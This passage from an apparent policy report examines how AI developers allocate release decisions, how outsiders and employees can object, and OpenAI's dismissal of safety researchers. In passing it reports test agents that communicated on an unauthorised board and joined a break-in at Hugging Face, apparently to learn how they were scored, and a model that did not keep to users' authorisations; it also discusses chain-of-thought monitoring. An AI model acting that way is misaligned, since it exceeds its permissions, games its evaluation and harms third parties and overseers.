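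When a separate company deploys the model, each company's responsibility depends largely on what it could have known and done. If a model has a hidden flaw that no customer could find, the developer should be responsible. If the developer clearly warns that the model is unsafe for diagnosis and a hospital uses it for diagnosis anyway, the hospital should be responsible. If the developer also knew that many hospitals were ignoring the warning but kept selling to them, both should be fully responsible, the hospital for how it used the model and the developer for continuing to supply it. The companies can agree by contract which of them pays, but both still have a duty to the patient.

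Developers may find public blame hard to pass on. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants read about an oil spill and judged the company that made the decisions about a faulty rig more responsible than the company that installed it. In four experiments with 1,777 people, *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* found that people trace a harmful series of actions back to its start and blame whoever began it. A developer that releases a model can look like both the company that made the decisions and the person who started the series.

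*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) supports this for AI. Participants gave the developer a strong causal role, but this significantly reduced the role they gave to the human user. They treated responsibility like Nozick's bucket. A careless hospital could benefit from that mistake, just as a developer benefits when people blame only the hospital. These studies measure how people assign causes and blame, which does not settle who deserves the blame.

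Rosenbacke and colleagues want deployers to keep decision records too, showing who acted on a model's output and who could have overruled it. For AI agents, which may keep running after the employee who set them up has left, they would require a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is only a rough guide. An agent without an owner is a simple example of a responsibility gap that a company can close.

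### What the people consulted take on

If responsibility comes with the power to decide and the knowledge to decide well, people a developer only consults take on very little of it. A hospital association that describes its members' weaknesses before a release has not approved the release. OpenAI accepted this when it introduced its council on well-being and said it remained responsible for its own decisions.

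Those who give advice are still responsible for it. If the association assures a developer that its members can install a repair within four weeks, without having asked any of them, it shares the blame for an attack in the fifth week. An evaluator who hides a bad result is more at fault. The developer is no less responsible in either case, because it chose whom to ask and could have checked the answer.

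Some organisations may refuse to take part because they fear that a company will later use their names to deflect criticism. A developer can reduce that fear by publishing, with each participant's consent, what they were asked and how they answered, and by never describing consultation as endorsement. This would also make it harder for the developer to shift blame onto participants, as the Zurich players did with B.

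Outsiders who gain real power over a release share responsibility for it. Hospitals that could delay a release, for example, would have to answer for how they used that power. An association that only wants to warn the developer may reasonably prefer not to have that power.

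## How developer hierarchies allocate the power to decide

A hospital association that wants to warn a developer about a release needs to reach someone who can act on the warning. Some safety frameworks describe in detail who recommends, who decides and who can overrule a decision, while others barely mention these roles. The table shows what six developers have made public about them.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who must be told | Who can reverse the decision |
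|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The committee or the board |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and much of the staff | The board; the trust can only change the board's membership |
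| Google DeepMind | Unclear | An "appropriate governance function" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the risks | Senior executives or their delegates | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

"Unclear" means that the framework leaves the question open. Someone may still have the power, since under ordinary company law a board can overrule the executives it employs. At Meta, the board's power may have little effect, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and could replace directors who overruled him.

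### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but no new version seems to have appeared by December 2026. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, therefore still applies. OpenAI still described it as the foundation for managing the most serious risks when it published its Frontier Governance Framework.

Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership may accept whatever risk remains and may also decide without the group's participation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI. The Safety and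 Security Committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, which the board can reverse.

The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the change and obtained several commitments before agreeing not to oppose it. The committee belongs to the foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

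On paper, few bodies at any frontier developer have as much power over a release as this committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the corporation's. Nearly all the other foundation directors sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the committee is less independent of the corporation than its place in the foundation suggests.

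Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the committee uses its power. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Executives may prepare a release more carefully because they know the committee could stop it, but an outsider such as a hospital has no way to check.

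### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's safety framework. Under version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, the officer and the chief executive together made "the ultimate determination" about a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the decision and the evidence behind it before Anthropic went ahead.

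Version 3 put more weight on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the risk from its models and explain why it is proceeding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that staff with regular clearance see these reports unredacted. The board and the trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, measured here against rivals' models. Anthropic therefore needs the consent of people who do not run it day to day if it argues that a rival would release anyway.

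Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads version 3.0 as giving the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust vetoes over large advances in capability. He also regards the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A company should revise its rules as it learns about a new technology, but a veto constrains the company less if the company can rewrite the policy that creates it.

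The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. Except in the special case of marginal risk, the trust seems to have no direct power to stop a release. It would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and a launch can be over long before new directors take office. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company has had many more shareholders to satisfy since it went public on 19 November 2026.

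The trust has nevertheless become better informed. Anthropic (2026) changed the policy in April so that the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. The trustees can also disagree publicly in their commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*.

The officer's independence is harder to assess. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role belongs with the decision-makers or with those meant to challenge their decisions. Kaplan probably understands the models better than an outsider would, but he also helps to build them, which gives him a stronger motive to believe they are safe.

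### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who reviews its models. Version 2.0 named three bodies: the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced these names with "appropriate governance function". The same councils may well still do this work, but outsiders can no longer learn from the framework where to send an objection or whether the body that receives it is only advisory.

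Version 3.0 also lets Google DeepMind justify a deployment by comparing the risk it adds with the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic's policy allows a similar argument but requires the board and the trust to approve it. Google DeepMind's framework does not appear to require comparable approval, although the company has the same incentive to underestimate the risk its own model adds.

Microsoft's framework makes senior executives or their delegates responsible for the decision and explains how AI governance fits into the rest of the company's management. Stelling and colleagues gave it their highest mark for describing its structure to outsiders. Meta's framework mentions a leadership team. xAI's describes only vaguely how the company decides and includes almost nothing on reporting to senior managers or the board.

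### SaferAI's comparison of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency across companies. The team weighted the criteria by importance and gave governance a quarter of the total.

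The median governance score among the 12 companies was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%, while OpenAI scored 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that had copied the best provision adopted by any of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 75%, the study's "peer ceiling". The 55-point gap between the median and this ceiling was the widest of the four areas studied. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying existing practices, both from each other and from banks and airlines, which have had risk officers and audit departments for decades.

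| Element of governance | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 75%, shared by six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI | 10 of the 12 scored at least 50% |
| Advisory committee | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver, 25% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Median of 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 9 of the 12 scored 10% or less |
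| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 7 of the 12 scored 0% |
| Central risk department | NVIDIA, 50% | Median of 0% |

Most companies scored fairly well on their rules for going ahead, but Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. A framework can specify which tests a model must pass and still omit what happens if an adviser objects. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% for its ability to challenge management, because leadership can decide without it.

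Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own procedures, and they normally report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. At an AI developer, they could find out whether the advisory committee had received every relevant test result before it recommended a launch. OpenAI's framework scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft's mentions internal audit, but it is not clear whether the auditors examine the risks themselves or only compliance with procedure.

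The scores measure what companies promise in a single document, so a developer with careful practices and a short framework scores poorly. Other rankings that also count research and model documentation place Google DeepMind well above Meta, while this one puts Meta slightly ahead overall. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%. None of this undermines the finding about unclear vetoes, which readers can check against the frameworks.

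Some frameworks became weaker while the study was under way. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments, and Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils in September. Neither company explained these changes. Anthropic published its reasons when version 3 of its framework dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The study assessed version 2.2, so Anthropic's score of 49% does not reflect that change or the powers the trust gained in April 2026.

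### The Deployment Safety Board

A committee with the power to approve models can't use it if nobody submits the models for approval. Before OpenAI had a safety framework, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor, which had to approve new models before either company deployed them. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 but later acknowledged it.

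OpenAI's directors struggled to find out what the joint committee had approved. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a meeting in late 2022 at which Altman told the board that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the committee had approved only one. According to Hagey, a director heard about the Indian test from an employee after Altman had failed to mention it. Toner has also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

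Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a later episode under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had told her that the legal department did not think a new model needed to go through the safety board, and that this did not match what the company's top lawyer told her. Hagey gives the same account and identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023.

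Murati's testimony gives only one side of a private conversation. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, and he returned within days. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded that concerns about product safety had not prompted it. But there is reason to worry about the Deployment Safety Board whether or not Altman was honest, because Microsoft itself acknowledged the Indian test. Although this joint committee could refuse approval, it had no power to make anyone request it.

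OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee is in a better position, since the company has promised to brief it on major releases. A simple improvement would be to send it the evaluators' reports directly, when the Safety Advisory Group receives them, so that the committee does not have to rely on those briefings.

### Two decisions to hold back

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

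This is good evidence that warnings from staff can reach someone with the power to act on them. OpenAI gave up a major product only weeks after launching its predecessor, in a market where rivals frequently release new models. But nobody seems to have reported who made the decision, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board's committee was involved.

It would help to know whether the committee or Altman made the decision. If the committee halted the release against Altman's wishes, the 2025 undertakings worked as the attorneys general intended. If Altman decided on the advice of his staff, the procedure also worked, but the public was relying on his judgement, and he could judge the next model differently without breaking any rule in the framework.

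It is easier to see who is responsible for Anthropic's decisions to hold back. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had also moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that Amodei denied that any specific incident had caused the delay and said he would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

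Amodei had already defended Anthropic's approach in October, including holding back Mythos for four months. The headline of Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*, comes from his words. By taking responsibility, he gave outsiders a person to question, which OpenAI has not done for either version of Astra. However, neither of the November reports mentions the board or the trust playing any part in the pause. A chief executive who answers for everything may be the right person to blame, but knowing that he is responsible does not tell outsiders who assessed the evidence or who could have overruled him.

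Investors can put pressure on such decisions, especially at a company that had been on the stock market for 11 days. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise could have had many causes, but it is some evidence that shareholders do not always punish caution.

### When the chief executive appoints the advisers

Altman, or a person he designates, appoints the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, so he controls who advises him. This is normal in business, and he has good reason to want people who know the models well. But if the group kept recommending against releases, he could replace its members with more optimistic ones and still truthfully say that the company had followed its safety procedure.

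There is no public evidence that Altman has done this, but the advisers may adapt without any pressure from him if they can see which recommendations he welcomes.

The board's committee could appoint some of the advisers and require its consent before anyone removes them. It could also require a written explanation whenever executives depart from the group's advice or decide without it. The executives would still make the final decision, but they could no longer shape the advice without the committee noticing. Anthropic already does something like this with its Risk Reports. The company selects the reviewers, but the trust must approve them.

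A company can separate its advisers too much from management. An adviser whom executives distrust may hear about problems late, and specialists who never work on a model will understand it less well. Having both internal and independent advisers would reduce these problems, provided that the independent ones can see the same test results as the internal ones.

### Models that nobody releases

A developer can also avoid these procedures by using a model internally, since most of the steps described so far apply when a developer wants to release something. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models with Critical capability, so a model below that level can be used inside the company for months before anyone has to approve a release. The Hugging Face break-in began during this pre-release stage.

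Developers have more reason to keep models internal as the models become useful for AI research. A developer can gain much of the commercial advantage of a powerful model by using it to help build the next one, while avoiding the scrutiny of a launch. The people who make everyday decisions about internal use are also likely to be more junior than those who approve a release, and may not consider that a new research tool could harm a hospital.

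Anthropic covers this stage more fully than most developers. Its Risk Reports include internal models that it judges could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Williams and Freund welcome this, and write that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic makes that judgement itself, so an internal model whose risks it underestimates may never appear in a report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment.

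In November the company added a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model may help with research on future models. Amodei also called for laws requiring companies to assess the risks of models they use internally. A fixed wait has an advantage over a test because nobody can argue that the model has passed it early. Two weeks would also give somebody outside the project time to read the evaluations and object, if the company gave anyone that role.

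Anthropic's policy also recommends that, once AI can automate most AI research, developers restrict and monitor internal use so that no employee can get round the rules, "up to and including the company's CEO". This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to such recommendations on its own. It would also be difficult to carry out if the chief executive could dismiss the person who enforces the rules, so that person would need to report to the board or the trust.

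### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers some matters that frameworks leave open. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duty to allocate responsibility.

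Signatories must define who is responsible for the most serious risks at every level of the company. The code separates four roles:

| Role | Who would normally have it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risk | Executives who also run the activities that create it, such as research and product development |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
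| Assurance | An internal audit department or similar body, with outside help where appropriate |

The distinction between owning a risk and monitoring it helps in judging roles such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. It makes sense for the officer to lead scientific work as well if he owns the risk, but a chief science officer is a poor choice if the role is to monitor the people who create it. The code lets companies adapt the arrangement to their own structure, so a signatory may have a defensible alternative, but it should be able to explain which role each person has.

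California's Senate Bill 53 is less specific. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework the internal governance practices that ensure it follows its own procedures. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This makes it harder for a company to treat internal deployment as a private matter, although the public does not see the summaries.

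A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for companies of this size, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that writes that a named committee "will" approve each release takes on a duty that a court could enforce, while one that refers to an "appropriate governance function" takes on hardly any. Regulators could counter this by setting minimum contents for the governance section, as the EU code does.

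Neither the code nor the California law requires a company to name the person who decided on a particular release, or gives a hospital or a software maintainer the right to have its objection considered. Both are useful after an accident because they make it easier to find out which office failed, but they let the company decide whether anyone outside it can influence the decision beforehand.

### Where an outside objection could enter

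A developer could add consultation and objection to its existing chain without creating a new institution. Consultation is best done while staff are still writing the reports on capabilities and safeguards. Evaluators can then add a hospital association's comments to the evidence, where everyone who later reads the report will see them. If the association speaks only to the chief executive, it depends on the chief executive to pass its comments on.

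Formal objections belong one step later, with the recommendation to leadership. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could attach each serious objection to its advice and say whether it thinks the planned safeguards adequately address it. Leadership would then have to answer the objection in writing before approving the release. This would add little work, because the group already prepares a written recommendation and the objectors would have done most of the rest.

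A body that management does not control should have the power to delay a release. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee is the obvious choice because it can already halt releases. It could accept objections directly from representatives of people at serious risk, rather than rely on executives to pass them on. To keep the number of objections manageable, it could accept them only for models that reach the High or Critical threshold.

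Anthropic's closest equivalent is the trust's power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. If software maintainers claimed that the company had underestimated how long repairs take, the trustees could ask a reviewer to examine the claim. But reports appear only every three to six months, and a release may come in between. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. This would give the directors a fixed point before each major release to consider objections.

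Directors are busy, and many would have to rely on the same internal reports as the executives. A board that approves every release after a short presentation contributes very little judgement beyond its formal approval. It would do better if it received the objections and the company's answers at least a week before the meeting, and if one director was assigned to speak to the objectors.

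## Dissent by employees

The engineers and evaluators who write a developer's internal reports see the evidence long before anyone outside does. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra ready for release two days before the first customers got it, and a hospital could not have objected to a fault it did not know about. Employees can object while a fault is still easy to fix, but the company that wants to launch controls their pay and promotion. They also do not represent the people at risk, so their dissent is valuable mainly because they know what the tests found.

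| What an employee can do | What should happen next | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree in a meeting | Colleagues answer at once | The person in charge forgets it, or takes later silence for agreement |
| Record a formal dissent | Somebody more senior answers in writing | The answer comes after the release |
| Stop the work | The activity halts until somebody has investigated | Staff are afraid to use the power, or use it too often |
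| Report to the board | Directors hear the concern directly | They rely on the executives to tell them whether it is justified |
| Tell somebody outside | A regulator, an evaluator or the public can act | Secrets get out, and the employee may lose their job |

The power to stop work is best suited to urgent dangers and to work that can be paused with little disruption. An engineer who sees test agents probing a stranger's website should be able to halt the run first and argue about it afterwards, because a false alarm would delay the work by only a few hours. Stopping a model's launch is much more disruptive, so a recorded dissent with a quick answer is usually a better way to object to a launch.

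### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to work. In a teleconference, Thiokol initially recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

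NASA's managers challenged the recommendation sharply. One said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their case until they felt nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund changed his mind, and four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

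When the teleconference resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody at Thiokol spoke. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials with final authority did not learn of the argument before the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

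The procedure produced a signed document in which Thiokol agreed to the launch, although its engineers never did. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove it safe. NASA asked for the company's position, so an engineer who spoke up after the managers had given it would have been contradicting his employers in front of their customer.

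The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers did not knowingly break the rules, contrary to the common view. The engineers' case looked weak by NASA's usual standards, partly because their own charts showed damage to the O-rings on a launch at 75°F. The charts omitted flights without damage. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident included those flights, it found damage on all four launches below 65°F but only three of the 20 warmer ones. The engineers were right to worry and had access to the data that supported them, but they had only a few hours to prepare their case. If their objection had automatically delayed the launch, someone might have plotted all the flights in time.

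### How NASA and the nuclear regulator handle dissent

NASA adopted its present dissent procedure after losing a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. During the flight, engineers had asked for photographs of the damaged wing, but managers did not obtain them. Today an employee who disagrees with a decision can accept it or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. Engineering and safety specialists also review each project. They have their own budget and reporting line, so they do not depend on the project's manager for their jobs.

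In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded that the shuttle *Discovery* was not ready, because foam might break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained why in public. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew safely that July. Griffin may have been right or just lucky, but everyone knew who had disagreed, who had decided and why. Scolese's dissent evidently did not end his career, since he later became acting head of NASA.

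The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a differing professional opinion. It is reviewed by a panel of three people who had no part in the original decision, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the three seats. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to the top of the agency. The employee can also ask the commission to publish the file.

In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed, he lost his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. Unlike the *Challenger* engineers, Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had not made the decision, although those people all worked for the agency he was criticising.

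Neither procedure removes the fear of retaliation. In a 2018 internal study of reprisal at the commission, some employees said that voicing a differing view had harmed their appraisals or careers. They may have been mistaken about the cause, but people who expect to be punished will keep quiet either way. Staff file only a few differing professional opinions a year, perhaps because they settle most disagreements earlier or because they think filing one is unwise. After McDonald testified about *Challenger*, Thiokol demoted him and restored him only when members of Congress protested.

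A developer could adopt the joint statement of facts and the independent panel almost unchanged. It would have to complete both faster, because Peck waited about a year for his final answer and a release can be only weeks away.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the value of reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. These notes can reveal that a model is planning something its users did not ask for.

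After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's researchers investigated, and the company allowed METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine internal records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test scored them.

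Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes disagreement over the investigation's scope. Korbak worried that METR would see too little, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the logs.

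Greenblatt had also drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs in which models reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before showing him the proposal.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. All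 three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

The former employees say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer | What OpenAI has said since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
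| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and shared no secrets | The same |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

On 8 October they published a four-page letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* says it was addressed to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, the bodies that advise on releases or can halt them. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators a place in the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi quotes another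 request, for clear rules on how staff may work with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter on monitoring and outside evaluation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons for the dismissals.

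### What nobody has established

The public does not know what information OpenAI believes the three mishandled, whether any leak of it harmed the company, or whether their safety work influenced the decision. Their account is more detailed than OpenAI's, but an employer has legitimate reasons not to publish personnel files, and the three may not know everything the investigators found. The timing is consistent with either retaliation or a genuine leak inquiry, which would naturally start with the people who talked to outsiders most.

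The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of Balesni hoped the dismissals resulted from "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. In that case, the dismissals would be unjust but not an attempt to silence the three researchers.

Two dismissals at OpenAI give some reason to suspect retaliation. In April 2024 the company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he disputed. By his account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, it had already given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about security. In January 2026 it dismissed an executive who had opposed ChatGPT's adult mode. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower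 Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that hardly anyone can prove a dismissal like hers was retaliation, and that colleagues notice this.

The effect on other staff does not depend on OpenAI's motive. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have surveyed them, but the fear would be reasonable. An employee who cannot tell which conversation led to three colleagues losing their jobs will probably avoid all conversations of that kind. OpenAI could reduce the damage without publishing anything by giving each of the three a written reason and letting somebody outside management check it against the evidence.

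On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI to ask what the three had shared and whether it had dismissed others for raising safety concerns. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they also alleged, citing the New York Times, that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

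If that account is accurate, the two employees warned about the right problem. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours before it happened. A replay is an easier test than live monitoring because the engineers already know what went wrong, but 30 hours would have been long enough to stop the agents. A procedure like NASA's would have required the executives to reply in writing and would have let the two employees take it to someone with less interest in the release date.

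It is also unclear how much the board's Safety and Security Committee knew. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three former employees objected that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. For example, Apollo Research may not publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

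### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to call for government action to slow the most advanced development so that safety research could catch up. Wang coined the term "pacing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. She counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers.

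The 10% share is Wang's own estimate, and the other 90% may have stayed silent out of disagreement, indifference or fear. By September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had both endorsed pacing. METR's report and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation came between the letter and these endorsements, so nobody can tell how much the letter contributed to them.

Employees do not always use their collective power to promote caution. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days they had defeated the board, which was supposed to check the chief executive. "Pacing the Frontier" also had many signatories, but they made no comparable threat.

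### Internal channels and the law

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which includes an anonymous hotline. Staff can also ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework promised an anonymous way to reach the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a way to reach the board if the complaint concerned the officer. These channels are mainly for reporting that the company has broken its own rules. An employee who thinks a planned release is bad even though the company followed its rules needs something closer to NASA's procedure.

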